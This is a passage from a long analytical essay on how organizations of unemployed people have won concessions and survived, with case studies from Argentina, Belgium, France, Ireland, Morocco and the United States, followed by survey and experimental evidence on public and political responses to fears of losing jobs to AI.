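Torre describes 1998 and 1999 as a lull in protest, which fits the blockade figures for 1998 but not for 1999. The figures may include blockades by farmers, teachers and others, so they only roughly measure protest by unemployed people. Lodola reports that on a single day in July 2001, the unemployed movement organized about 145 blockades with 40,000 to 50,000 participants. That is roughly 300 people per blockade, far too few to impress a government by marching.

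Lodola tested whether protest brought provinces more money from the Plan Trabajar programme by comparing Argentina's 24 provinces in each year from 1996 to 2001. Provinces with more blockades by unemployed people received more money, but only in some years. The study supports the organizers' belief that protest brought funding, but the sample is small, and a large province is likely to have both more blockades and more money. The funding may also have led to protest, since Garay argues that the programme encouraged it.

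Party politics also affected where the federal government sent emergency employment programmes. Giraudy's *Distributive Politics of Emergency Employment Programs in Argentina (1993-2002)* (2007) found that governors from De la Rúa's political camp were less likely to receive them.

### Two million payments

The economy collapsed at the end of 2001. De la Rúa's government restricted cash withdrawals and stopped much of its food aid and many relief payments. Crowds looted nearly 300 shops, dozens of people died in the unrest, and De la Rúa resigned. In 2002 more than a fifth of the labour force was unemployed, and 58% of Argentines were below the poverty line.

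On 28 January 2002 the FTV and the CCC led a large march to the presidential palace to demand a basic income. Two days later the new president, the Peronist Eduardo Duhalde, told the groups' leaders, D'Elía and Alderete, that he would soon launch something similar. The *Heads of Household* programme, which began in April, paid unemployed parents 150 pesos a month, about 40 dollars after the devaluation, until they found a formal job. By the end of the year it reached two million households.

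Duhalde's payment plan was the largest gain of the piqueteros' first decade, but they did not win it alone. The CTA had collected about three million signatures for a basic income, and a committee that included churches, unions and employers had discussed the plan. Duhalde also needed to calm the country and rebuild his party's support. Governors and mayors, most of them from his party, distributed about 90% of the payments. The organizations of the unemployed distributed only about 10%, though that was still around 200,000 payments.

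Groups further to the left kept protesting. In June 2002 police killed two young activists when demonstrators tried to block the Pueyrredón Bridge into Buenos Aires. After a public outcry, Duhalde shortened his term and brought the presidential election forward.

Néstor Kirchner won the presidency in 2003 and offered friendly leaders government posts and money for housing and small businesses. D'Elía became an undersecretary for land and housing. His organization and its allies switched from blockades to private negotiation. Alderete got much less and went into opposition.

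### Decline, and a change of members

Unemployment fell from 20% in 2003 to 8.5% in 2007. *Grievances matter*, a thesis on these years, describes how the unemployed workers' movement lost members, support and public influence. Better job prospects were probably the main reason, but they don't fully explain the decline, because the movement stepped up its protests in 2005, when unemployment was already down to 13%. By then Kirchner had won over some of its leaders and was refusing to negotiate with the others. The public had also lost patience with the protests. After a violent one in 2004, nearly two-thirds of people in one poll opposed the government's policy of not using force against protesters.

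Torre's account ends in 2007, when blockades had become rare and the remaining marches were small. In 2009 the government created a monthly allowance for the children of unemployed and informal workers, which reached 3.4 million children in its first year. Parents who met the conditions could get it without going through an organization. This is fairer to people who can't attend marches, but it also removes one of the main reasons to join an organization.

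Another reason the organizations recovered is that governments kept creating work programmes. *La política asistencial de la extrema derecha argentina* (2026) describes programmes run through social organizations as a central part of Argentine welfare since 2009. In 2009, neighbourhood groups started a fight over access to one of these programmes. *The struggle of the unemployed workers' organizations* (2018) found that they lost ground to groups with ties to unions or parties.

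Many organizations also began to describe their members as workers in the *popular economy* rather than as unemployed. These workers, such as waste recyclers and members of building or sewing cooperatives, had work but no employer. The best-known of these organizations, the Union of Workers of the Popular Economy (UTEP), acts as a union for these workers. The change made the movement less vulnerable to falling unemployment, which had hurt it badly after 2003.

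Governments increasingly treated these groups as representatives of informal workers. *Perspectivas de la actual política de empleo en la Argentina* reports that some of the groups joined the social development ministry under President Alberto Fernández (2019–2023). Giusto (2020), a hostile observer, complains in *Ocho años consecutivos con más de 5.000 piquetes* that "piquetero unions" were negotiating directly with the president and had eclipsed many traditional unions. Giusto's firm counted more than 5,000 pickets a year for eight years in a row, though other groups block roads too.

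### Did people march because they had to?

Critics accuse the organizations of *clientelism*, the exchange of public benefits for political support. They say the organizations took over the role of political brokers and made poor people march to keep their income. Nobody seriously disputes that attendance counted toward benefits, since leaders openly defended keeping attendance registers.

Later accusations were stronger. La Voz's *Pese a la crisis, los piqueteros perdieron poder para reclamar contra Milei* reports that a government hotline received more than 20,000 complaints of possible extortion by organizations that wanted people at their protests. Federal judges were investigating leaders. The complaints equal about 1.5% of the 1.3 million people then on the main programme, but the share who were threatened could be lower or higher, because some complaints may be false and some victims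 may have been too afraid to call.

The organizations reply that they won the places by protesting, and that it was fair to give them to those who had protested. Torre adds that the rule taught members to credit their own efforts rather than a broker's favour. *Neoliberal Workfare and the Battle for Grassroots Control in Argentina* describes the Frente de Organizaciones en Lucha, which ran state-funded places by its own principles and kept its political independence. *Los movimientos de desocupados y la promesa de igualdad social* argues that the movements limited the reach of the parties' patronage networks.

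I think the critics are right about pressure to attend but wrong to treat these groups as ordinary party machines. Party brokers are supposed to deliver votes, and the piquetero groups couldn't. In 2003 the two left-wing lists that Torre mentions won only 2.45% and 0.84% of the vote for Congress in Buenos Aires province, and when the CCC told people to abstain, turnout rose. Members could also leave. An anthropologist whom Torre cites found that people moved between organizations, or between an organization and a Peronist broker, depending on who could help them. Many said they were "with the piqueteros" rather than piqueteros themselves.

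But leaving is only a real choice if someone else has a place to offer. Rewarding people who helped win a new benefit is also different from threatening to take away money a family already lives on, though the same register could be used for both. Leaders could become dependent too. Torre describes those who joined Kirchner's government as subordinate to political decisions they didn't control.

### Payments without intermediaries

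Javier Milei became president in December 2023 after promising to end the role of intermediaries in social programmes. The largest programme, Potenciar Trabajo, had more than 1.3 million recipients when he was elected, according to El Cronista's *Potenciar Trabajo*. His government at first kept paying recipients but cut all funding to the organizations. The previous government had spent 30 billion pesos in a year on the units that ran productive projects, according to La Voz's *La motosierra de Milei pasó por los intermediarios*. Milei's government then split Potenciar Trabajo into Volver al Trabajo ("Back to Work"), which provided job training for people aged 18 to 49, and a programme that supported older people and mothers of large families.

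El Cronista's *Adiós Potenciar Trabajo* reports that the ministry in charge credited the reform and the hotline with helping to eliminate pickets. The ministry exaggerated, but the organizations clearly lost strength. They had used state money to provide food and transport for protesters, and they no longer had places to give out. Some turned to the governor of Córdoba province for help, according to La Voz's *Los piqueteros se refugiaron en Llaryora*.

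This fits Garay's argument, since protest fell when the organizations lost control of the money, even though recipients still received it. But prosecutors were pursuing some of the leaders at the same time, which may also have contributed to the decline.

In March 2026 the government announced that it would close the Volver al Trabajo programme in April and offer training vouchers instead. *Consecuencias de la eliminación del programa Volver al Trabajo*, by the left-wing party Libres del Sur, defends the programme and says it had supported soup kitchens, childcare, gardens and cooperatives. Organizations went to court, which seems to have delayed the closure by a few months. A ruling in July allowed the closure to go ahead, and Perfil's *Movimientos sociales preparan marchas, piquetes y una Marcha Federal contra el Gobierno* (2026) reported that more than 900,000 people would lose 78,000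 pesos a month from August.

The closure brought back the blockades. A sympathetic motion in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house of Congress, describes dozens of them across the country. La Nación's *Violento enfrentamiento entre piqueteros y las fuerzas de seguridad* (2026) reports that on 22 July UTEP and the Polo Obrero, a Trotskyist organization, tried to block roads into the capital and clashed with security forces at the Pueyrredón Bridge. Some of the protesters were on their way to join a pensioners' march, according to Misson's *Nuevas protestas en Argentina contra el gobierno de Javier Milei* (2026).

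In August the organizations marched with trade unions and left-wing parties, who together promised more street protests (Casado 2026, *Sindicatos, movimientos e izquierda marcharon por San Cayetano*). On 6 October they were still demanding the programme's return, and gathered outside the former social development ministry without blocking traffic (Fuego Simondet 2026, *Los piqueteros protestaron contra Pettovello y los jueces de la Corte*). Without a recent count of blockades, it is hard to say how strong they still are. In 1997 blocking a highway for a week won places for thousands of people, but more than six months of lawsuits and protests in 2026 had at best postponed the loss.

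## Unions, advice centres, graduate associations and online groups

The piqueteros lost much of their strength when the Argentine government stopped letting them hand out places on its work programmes. Most organizations of unemployed people struggle to keep members, who can't afford much in dues, hope to leave soon and have no workplace where they would meet. Piven remarks in Bloomberg Law's *Workers Press for Power in Rare Advance for U.S. Labor Movement* (2021) that unemployed people have lost touch with one another and with the employer they might have fought. An organization can make up for this with a *selective incentive*, a benefit only for people who join or take part. In other countries the incentive has been an unemployment payment, advice, a chance of a government job, or answers about a delayed claim.

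### Belgian unions that pay unemployment benefits

In Belgium, three unions pay unemployment benefits to their members, and a public fund pays everyone else. The arrangement grew out of the *Ghent system*, which began in 1900 and gave public subsidies to unemployment funds run by unions. *Unemployment Insurance in Interwar Belgium* reports that union membership grew strongly in the slump of the 1930s, which also brought administrative chaos and financial trouble. Insurance became compulsory after the Second World War, but the unions kept paying the benefits.

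Clasen and Viebrock (2008), in *Voluntary unemployment insurance and trade union membership*, explain that this helps a union because the prospect of benefits gives workers a reason to join and helps keep them as members in a downturn, when the union would otherwise lose them. According to *Ghent revisited*, the union membership rate is lower in Belgium than in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, where union funds run the insurance itself, but the Belgian rate is still higher than in the 1970s. A Belgian welder who loses her job can therefore stay in an organization whose other members have jobs and can strike.

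The unions also know a lot about people without work. The socialist union's database covers about 45% of Belgium's long-term unemployed, according to Belga's *Union takes legal action against plan to limit unemployment benefits*. When the government proposed to stop benefits after two years, the union used this database to estimate that about 145,000 people would be affected, while the employment minister spoke of 100,000. A later parliamentary estimate was 184,000 people by July 2027. The three figures may cover different periods, so they don't show whose estimate was better.

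Belgium had been unusual in Europe for paying unemployment benefits without a fixed end date. Parliament passed a limit in the summer of 2025, and the first people lost their benefits in January 2026. The unions had held demonstrations and strikes against the government's programme, but the government made only minimal changes, according to Social Europe's *Belgium’s Workers Rise Against Austerity as Government Doubles Down on Cuts* (2025). The unions also asked the Constitutional Court to annul the law. The court refused to suspend the rules for people already receiving benefits and left the annulment request for later (The Brussels Times, *Constitutional Court rejects request to suspend unemployment reform*).

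The unions planned information sessions for people about to lose their benefits, along with help appealing to the labour courts and applying for local welfare. Such help is useful, but much less so than stopping the law would have been. The protests continued, and tens of thousands of people joined one in May 2026. By then the demands centred on pensions and purchasing power (Education International, *Belgium*, 2026). Unemployed members of a large union have powerful allies, but most members have other worries, and the union has to attend to those too.

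### Does the money compromise the unions?

The Belgian unions received a fee of about €169 million in 2024 to cover the cost of paying benefits. Demesmaeker (2026), in *Wetsvoorstel tot wijziging van het koninklijk besluit van 16 september 1991*, a bill from the prime minister's party, estimates that the time limit will reduce the number of payments by about 42%. The government plans to cut the fee by about 16%, and Demesmaeker wants a larger cut. The unions are therefore fighting a law that reduces their own revenue as well as depriving their members of an income, so opponents can easily call them self-interested.

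Two opposition liberals, Van Quickenborne and Bertrand (2025), want to end the unions' role. In *Wetsvoorstel tot wijziging van de besluitwet van 28 december 1944*, they object that unions earn a fee for each file, regardless of how long the person stays unemployed or how little the union does to help them back to work. They add that the unions do a public job with public money but don't have to answer to parliament.

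Van Quickenborne and Bertrand also argue that a single public fund would be cheaper. The socialist union had pointed out that a full-time union employee handled 11,062 payments in 2022, compared with 1,932 at the public fund. The two reply that counting files is fairer, because some files never lead to a payment, and that the difference then nearly disappears. But by their own figures, the public fund has 20% of the files and makes 13% of the payments, so counting files only reduces the unions' lead from nearly six to one to a little over three to one.

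The point about incentives is harder to dismiss, but the same incentive gives Belgian unions a reason, often lacking elsewhere, to look after people without work. The American labour activist Bill Fletcher has urged unions to organize the unemployed in successive recessions, and has found most unions unwilling to spend much on people who aren't voting members. The government's power to set the fee and change the formula is probably a greater danger to a Belgian union's independence than the incentive.

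*Solidarity Insurance*, a proposal from the American research institute PERI, would bring part of this model to the United States. Unions and other worker groups could pay out unemployment benefits and help people claim them, and a tax on AI platforms would fund an extra benefit for workers displaced by AI. Similar reforms might raise employers' average cost from about 0.6% of wages to about 2%. American worker groups already help some people claim benefits, and Equitable Growth's *Labor Organizations and Unemployment Insurance* finds that they make the system easier to use and narrow racial and educational gaps in who gets benefits, though its evidence is descriptive. If these groups also paid out the benefits, a hostile government could take that role away from them, as Van Quickenborne and Bertrand propose to do in Belgium.

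### The French protests of winter 1997–98

France had about three million unemployed people in late 1997, and four national groups spoke for them. Three were associations, AC!, APEIS and MNCP, and the fourth was a network of committees of unemployed people inside the CGT, a large union confederation with ties to the Communist Party. Jungle World, a German weekly, put their combined membership at about 30,000, or roughly 1% of the unemployed.

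The protests began over an emergency fund that local benefit offices kept for people in serious difficulty. In the Marseille area, the CGT committees had for several years got the offices to pay out whatever was left in the fund each December. In 1997 the government moved most of the money to charities and other bodies, so nothing was left at the end of the year. This explanation comes from Internationalist Communist Union's *France*, a far-left account hostile to the government, but it fits the protesters' first demand, which The Nation's *Ils Accusent…* reports was a Christmas bonus of about $500 for every unemployed person.

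Protesters then occupied the benefit offices. Eurofound reports that they held 13 offices outside Paris on 5 January 1998 and 26 the next day, out of 636. On 7 January about 3,000 people marched in Paris and as many in Marseille. The last 18 occupied offices were cleared on 10 January, some with police help.

These were small numbers for a country of France's size, and the protesters never held more than a few per cent of the offices. Yet ministers had to answer for the protests in parliament, and Join-Lambert's *Chômage : mesures d'urgence et minima sociaux*, an official report to the prime minister, covered the problems the protesters had raised. Disagreement among the governing parties helped them. The Communists and Greens in the government generally supported the protests. Martine Aubry, the Socialist employment minister, called the occupations illegal but also told the Assemblée nationale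 that unemployed people were coming out of their isolation to act together.

The CGT helped lead the protests. Two other big union confederations, the CFDT and FO, opposed them, according to The Militant, an American socialist newspaper. This may have been partly because the protesters were occupying benefit offices that unions ran jointly with employers.

The four groups wanted minimum benefits to rise by 1,500 francs a month and people under 25 to qualify for the minimum income. Eurofound reports that the government's measures met neither demand. One concession was a transport voucher for unemployed people in greater Paris, worth 35 German marks (about 120 francs) a month, or 8% of the increase the groups had asked for. Most regional transport companies already offered something similar.

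The concessions also divided the movement. APEIS and the CGT committees welcomed them, while AC! and MNCP were critical. The CGT's Communist ties may have made its committees more willing to accept an offer from a government that included Communists, among them the transport minister who granted the vouchers. But APEIS had its own reason to be pleased, because it had lobbied for cheaper transport for some time. The groups called another march for 7 March. Fleury (2001) later wrote in *Le mouvement des chômeurs en France* that the movement seemed to have quietened down.

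The alliance with the CGT gave the French protesters experienced organizers and a national network, which let a few thousand people act in many towns in the same week. But nobody went on strike for higher minimum benefits, so the protesters lacked the union's main means of pressure.

### Ireland's national organization and its grants

The Irish National Organisation of the Unemployed (INOU) has lasted far longer by doing quieter work, such as advising people on welfare rights, training the staff of local groups and lobbying officials. Delegates, who include unemployed people and others working against unemployment, set its policies at an annual conference.

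The Irish National Organisation of the Unemployed (INOU) had its greatest influence in the 1990s. From 1987, Irish governments negotiated national agreements on pay and policy with unions, employers and farmers, a system called *social partnership*. Unemployment was high, and none of these groups mainly represented people without work. Larragy (2006) describes how this called the system's legitimacy into question, and how the government eventually let community and voluntary organizations join the talks. The INOU was one of the driving forces among them.

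It is hard to say what the INOU won at the talks apart from its seat. Larragy disagrees with writers who dismiss the community groups' role altogether, but concedes in the abstract of *Origins and Significance of the Community and Voluntary Pillar* that their influence waned after the unemployment crisis passed. A seat at the talks was most useful while politicians needed to show that they were listening to the unemployed. The INOU couldn't strike, and walking out would have harmed the government less once few people were out of work.

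The advice work continued regardless. In 2016 the government gave the INOU €255,600 to provide information around the country, which would pay for a handful of staff (Department of Social Protection, *Tánaiste announces funding of €255,600 for Irish National Organisation for the Unemployed*, 2016). The organization was still running in 2025 and had a plan for the years to 2029. A grant like this can make an organization careful about whom it offends. There is no clear sign that the grant changed the INOU's positions, but self-censorship would be hard to detect from outside.

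The Philadelphia Unemployment Project, an American group, shows how casework and campaigning can support each other. It helps unemployed people keep their homes, partly by representing them when a state mortgage programme turns them down. In 2009, when the governor's budget had only $11 million for that programme, the group asked Pennsylvania for at least $20 million, citing the programme's records of approvals and rejections (Philadelphia Unemployment Project, 2009). In 2020 it joined the city in court to defend emergency protections for renters, and they won (Reinvestment Fund, 2020).

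Casework can also take up most of an organization's time. When the pandemic began, hundreds of Philadelphians with stuck benefit claims called Ted Kelly, one of the project's organizers. Several said the governor's office had given them the number.

### Morocco's unemployed graduates

Unemployed Moroccan graduates have organized since the early 1990s to demand government jobs. Their degrees help them organize in some of the ways a shared workplace helps a union, because they know who belongs to the group and want the same thing from the same employer. Many also expected a secure career, and Kurer and colleagues found in Europe that worsening prospects led to more protest among people who had expected to be safe.

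AP described almost daily protests in Rabat, the capital, over several years, including one march of about 2,000 people. In December 2005, six members of one graduate group tried to burn themselves alive, though none was seriously hurt.

Before 2006, the government could hire protesting graduates directly into the civil service. Times Higher Education reports that when an earlier government offered more posts, those still without work protested harder. Similarly, in Argentina, road blockades spread after the government began offering places in work programmes to protesters who reopened the roads. In 2006 the government abolished direct hiring, and in February 2011 a new law required all applicants to pass an entrance exam.

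The law came when uprisings had just toppled the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt and Moroccans had begun to protest too. In April the government issued a decree that allowed people with master's degrees and doctorates to enter public jobs directly until the end of 2011, and in July it signed a memorandum with the graduates' groups. It hired 4,304 graduates, according to MIPA's *The Resurrection of the “Diplômés Chômeurs” Protests in Morocco*. Few organizations of unemployed people have won so many permanent jobs at once. But the graduates had been protesting for about twenty years, and the main change in 2011 was that the government had become afraid of unrest.

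The decree did nothing for people with lower degrees or none, who make up most of the unemployed. The 4,304 who got jobs no longer needed the movement, and the rest were in the same position as before once the exception ended. Moroccan law also makes it hard for informal groups to protest, because only legally recognized organizations may do so, and they need permission in advance (Arab Reform Initiative's *Why Morocco’s Youth Employment Policies Continue to Fail*).

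The movement has still survived, probably because new graduates replace those who leave. In January 2026 the branch in the city of Taza held several sit-ins and a march within a week. According to Fes News, the branch complained that local officials had broken their promises. The graduates seem to have stayed more independent than the piqueteros, who managed state programmes, but they depend on officials in another way, since only the state can give them what they want.

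### American claimant groups in 2020 and 2021

In March 2020, new American claims for unemployment benefits tripled the previous weekly record and then doubled again. With offices closed and phone lines jammed, people turned to one another online. A California group that a filmmaker started for friends grew to more than 37,000 members and built its own help website, according to KQED's *Applying for Unemployment in California*. A group in Washington State gained more than 7,500 members in May. Members explained forms, shared job leads and comforted people whose benefits hadn't arrived. One member of a Texas group asked the others to pray for a successful appeal (The Texas Tribune, 2020).

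Online groups cost almost nothing to join and need no meeting place, but they don't reach everyone. In a national survey of people who had been unemployed between 2019 and 2024, NELP's *The Unemployed Worker Study* found that 18% had used an online forum or site for help, while 43% had used no help. Among people with a high school diploma or less, 48% had used none, compared with 33% of people with a bachelor's degree.

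Most of these groups began as places to get help with a claim, but several national campaigns tried to turn them into a political force. The largest one reported in the press was Unemployed Action, which the Center for Popular Democracy, a progressive advocacy group, created in June 2020. It linked up with local Facebook groups, ran a relief fund, and trained members to confront politicians on camera. Its members slept outside the homes of Wisconsin politicians and outside Georgia's labour department.

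A few dozen people protested in Atlanta in July 2021, when a Facebook group for Georgia claimants had 17,000 members. Even if all the protesters belonged to the group, fewer than one member in 200 took part. One laid-off worker stayed at home because she couldn't spare the petrol for an 80-mile round trip.

Two theatre workers who had lost their jobs lobbied Congress through their campaign, ExtendPUA. HuffPost reported in late 2020 that the campaign had arranged more than 30 meetings with Senate offices, included over 100 unemployed people in them and sent lawmakers more than 20,000 emails. The two wanted Congress to restore a $600 weekly supplement that had lapsed in July and to save other programmes that were about to expire. In December Congress restored the supplement at $300.

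The lobbying may have helped, but Congress had passed the original $600 in March, before any of these national campaigns existed, so it had other reasons to act. The campaigns failed to stop 26 states from ending the extra payments before they expired in September 2021, or to get the payments extended past that date. The permanent reforms the campaigners wanted never became law.

Brecher, an American labour historian, thinks the quick payments of 2020 slowed mass organizing. He contrasts this with the early 1930s, when the unemployed could expect little help. His view is plausible, though social distancing also kept people apart. Many of those who did organize were angry because the money hadn't arrived.

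In Covert's *Soaring Pandemic Unemployment*, an official at the Center for Popular Democracy admits that the campaign had lost momentum by 2023 and that members who were back at work now organized over stolen wages and poor conditions. Another group, Unemployed Workers United, had contacted more than two million people and claimed a base of about 300,000, but it too had shifted to helping people in insecure jobs. Organizers did help raise the maximum weekly benefit in Louisiana. The federal government also created an office to modernize the benefit system, but Congress halved its funding in 2023.

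The Facebook groups were independent because they needed hardly any money. The national campaigns had to pay staff, and Unemployed Action's parent organization got its money from unions and the foundations of two billionaires. The campaign could last only as long as someone was willing to fund it, though nobody has shown that the donors dictated its demands.

### The five forms beside the older movements

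The table adds the American and British movements between the wars and the piqueteros.

| Organization | What members received | Whom it pressed | What changed | How long it lasted | Cost in independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian unions | benefit payments, advice, help with appeals | national government, courts | they failed to stop the two-year limit | since 1900, in changing forms | the state sets their fee and can end their role |
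| French associations and CGT committees | help with local claims, transport vouchers | benefit offices, national government | small concessions, no general rise in benefits | main protests lasted one winter | ties to a union and a governing party may have softened some groups |
| Ireland's INOU | advice, training | ministers and officials | a seat in national talks, with less influence later | 1990s or earlier to the present | relies partly on state grants |
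| Moroccan graduates | a chance of a public job | national and local government | 4,304 jobs in 2011 | early 1990s to 2026 | little visible, though only the state can meet their demand |
| American online groups | help with claims, company | state agencies, Congress | a higher maximum benefit in Louisiana, no lasting federal reform | mostly 2020 to 2022 | none for Facebook groups, donors for national campaigns |
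| Interwar movements | food, rent money, help against eviction | relief offices, landlords, governments | reversed relief cuts in several cities, and Britain's 1935 standstill | 1921–39 in Britain, 1930–41 in the US | parties used them for their own ends |
| Piqueteros | places on work programmes, food | governments, by blocking roads | thousands of places, and a share in winning the 2002 payments | 1996 to 2026, with long declines | state money, and leaders who joined the government |

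Protesters won most clearly when they asked for something an official could grant at once and the official was under pressure to agree. An Argentine governor could get a highway reopened by offering places on work programmes, and Moroccan ministers could sign a decree. The American campaigns of 2021 asked Congress to rebuild the whole benefit system, which takes months of bargaining, and they had no way to put it under similar pressure. Size mattered much less. A few thousand protesters worried the French government, while a Facebook group with 17,000 members had little effect.

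Jonah Furman, a former union organizer for Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign, argues in Adler-Bell's *Organizing the Unemployed* (a 2020 magazine article with the same title as Rosenzweig's history) that unemployment is the weakest position from which to fight, because the unemployed have only their numbers. This is less true in Belgium, where unemployed people belong to the same unions as workers who can strike. But those unions lost the fight over the time limit on benefits, so that leverage isn't always enough. They may have helped keep benefits free of a fixed end date until 2025, a kind of success that a list of recent protests would miss.

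An organization's survival seems to depend mainly on a steady income and a service that people need even when unemployment is low. The Belgian unions and the INOU have both. The Moroccan graduate associations have neither, but they still gain new members when the economy improves. Organizations with a steady income usually depend to some extent on whoever provides it, and those that rely on public money have mostly used courts, negotiations and permitted marches. The piqueteros are the main exception. They relied on state programmes and still blocked roads for years, which they could do while governments were afraid to cut them off.

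These patterns are only tentative because they rest on seven cases from different countries and decades. High unemployment, a nervous government or a coming election could explain some of the wins just as well as what the organizers did.

### The groups that left no records

Failed groups are hard to find. In 2020 a council of unemployed workers in Portland, Oregon, modelled itself on the Communist councils of the 1930s and had about twenty regular members. A similar committee in Austin, Texas, left a web page with the slogan "Don't starve, organize!" Fletcher worked on a project to organize the unemployed after the 2008 crash, but it collapsed when its union partners moved their resources to the 2010 elections. We know about the Portland council and Fletcher's project mainly because Adler-Bell interviewed people involved in them.

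Missing records can badly distort estimates of how often jobless groups succeed. Suppose 100 groups form in a recession and 20 of them win something. If historians later find records of 15 of the winners but only 8 of the others, the success rate will appear to be about two-thirds instead of a fifth.

The bias also affects which features appear to help groups survive. A grant produces press releases, accounts and annual reports, so a funded group is easier to find than an unfunded one, even if both closed after three years. Public money may therefore seem to help more than it does. Disruptive groups are also easier to find than quiet ones, because newspapers report a blocked highway but not an unattended meeting in a church hall.

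A better test would start with all the groups that formed in one place and year and follow each one, including those that closed within a month. The American Facebook groups of 2020 would suit this well, because many have a recorded founding date, a membership count and years of posts.

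## How the public and politicians respond to the prospect of losing work to AI

Almost all the direct evidence on AI and politics comes from people who fear losing their work rather than people who have lost it. The two groups may act differently. In Europe, people in occupations with worsening prospects protested more, while unemployment itself made little difference. Surveys and experiments about AI can show how people react to a threat, but they are a poor guide to what the same people would do a year after a layoff.

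### Fears and losses so far

In March 2026, American workers thought on average that they had a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) had surveyed about 25,000 workers since December 2024 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, but before March they had asked this question only of respondents who used AI at work.

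The workers put their risk at 20% on average, but about half put it below 5%. If that half averaged 2%, the other half must have averaged 38%. Some people may have given high answers only because they had no idea, but AI seems to worry part of the workforce a great deal and the rest hardly at all.

People who used AI at work gave a higher figure (25%) than people who didn't (18%), and those who used it for more hours a week were more worried still. The most worried users were more likely to use it for coding or mathematics, and the least worried for writing. Hartley and colleagues think that people judge the threat by watching what AI can do. That is plausible, though people in threatened jobs may also have more reason to use it.

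The same study found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI, and concludes that the fears are not borne out. That conclusion goes a little too far, because respondents in March 2026 were making predictions about the period up to March 2028, and data from earlier years can't prove them wrong. Some other researchers have already found fewer jobs for young people in exposed occupations.

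Many young Americans think the losses have begun. Axios' *Youth poll*, taken in July and August 2026, found that 27% of adults aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. This doesn't require many layoffs. Suppose each person would hear about it if any of 50 acquaintances lost a job to AI, and that a share *p* of workers has done so:

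chance of knowing at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

If *p* is only 0.6%, the result is 26%. Some people will also be wrong about why an acquaintance was dismissed. But their belief may matter as much politically as the real reason, because people who blame AI for a friend's layoff are less likely to think the friend was at fault.

Through 2025, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found in *The Politics of AI*, Democrats and Republicans did not clearly differ in how likely they thought they were to lose their jobs to AI. By early 2026 there was a gap of 4.2 percentage points. Democrats also use AI at work more often, but that difference disappears among people with the same education, so it reflects the jobs they do. The gap in fear remains among people with the same education, which may be an early sign that people are taking their view of AI from their party.

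### An experiment with 11,418 people

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether politicians could mobilize people by talking about AI and automation. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. Most respondents knew little about the subject. Given three answers to choose from, only 24% correctly said that systems like ChatGPT work by prediction. But 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

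The researchers then assigned people at random to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or nothing. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers.

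Afterwards, everyone said whether politicians should intervene and gave two reasons. They could also choose one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements, or decline to sign any. Among people who had read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

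| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no clear change |

The study's subtitle is "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", and the optimistic and balanced statements did have that effect. A politician who wanted to mobilize people against job losses, though, would use something like the pessimistic statement, which persuaded people that the government should act but had no measurable effect on their own readiness to act.

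The exception was people over 65, who became about 7 points more willing to sign after the pessimistic statement. Battiston and colleagues compared many groups, so this result could be due to chance. But few people over 65 have a job to lose, so it fits their broader finding that the statements changed people's views about the economy and not about their own jobs. No statement made people think they were more likely to be replaced.

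Almost 43% of the sample chose a petition they said they would sign, but only about 3% of the sample signed one, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. The link came at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number who signed. If the same ratio applied to the people the optimistic statement discouraged, its 3-point effect would mean about two fewer signatures per thousand readers. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether the statements affected whether people signed.

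People also signed milder petitions than the general pessimism would suggest. The balanced petition received 52% of the signatures and the pessimistic one 36%. In a follow-up survey a couple of months later, people associated the balanced petition most with happiness and least with anger and fear. By then the statements no longer had a detectable effect on which policies people wanted.

About a third of the people who started the survey dropped out. Some left when they had to answer questions about the statement correctly to continue, and these people were more often young, poor, less educated or outside the labour force. The results held when the researchers gave more weight to similar people who stayed. But the experiment still describes the general public much better than it describes people without work.

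### Why blaming politicians worked better on the unemployed

In the 2016 experiment by Aytaç and colleagues, a text that blamed politicians for unemployment made unemployed Americans more willing to vote. The pessimistic statement about AI did not have this effect, although it looks similar.

The two experiments had different participants. Most of those who read about AI had not lost a job, and the text about blame had not affected employed people in 2016 either, so the experiments agree on this point more than they conflict.

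The messages also differed in what they gave people to be angry about. The 2016 text described something that had already happened to its readers and named who was responsible. The AI statement described a future harm and came from a politician who promised to deal with it. Readers who believed the promise had less reason to act, and the statement didn't tell the rest whom to blame. This explanation is untested. Researchers could test it by showing displaced workers a text that blames their layoff on a named employer's decision to use AI, or on a government that allowed it.

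Signing a public petition on an unfamiliar subject is different from voting in a presidential election less than three weeks away. In the election, many people already know how they would vote, so a message only has to make them care a little more.

Battiston and colleagues found that AI barely featured in the election programmes or the leaders' Facebook posts of the main parties in the three countries, and they suggest that their results help explain why. They also cite research by Borwein and colleagues in which promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was automation than when it was offshoring. A party therefore can't be sure of gaining anything by raising the subject. But the 64% who want politicians to intervene may not be very disappointed by this silence, because people can easily agree in a survey that something should be done without caring about it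 more than about rent or crime.

### When workers see AI do their own job

A general statement about the economy may be too remote to change anyone's views. In an unpublished 2025 experiment, which Battiston and colleagues describe briefly, Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected workers' support for policies that restrict technology, such as an automation tax or AI regulation, but not their support for ordinary redistribution. So workers who see the threat to their own job may care more about keeping it than about being compensated for losing it.

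*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), a British experiment with 1,041 working-age adults, points to a different result. Participants who used generative AI did not feel more at risk afterwards and liked the technology better, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. The contrast may arise partly because using a tool is a different experience from watching it do your job. The British participants also used the AI of 2023, which could do much less than the systems American workers were judging in 2026.

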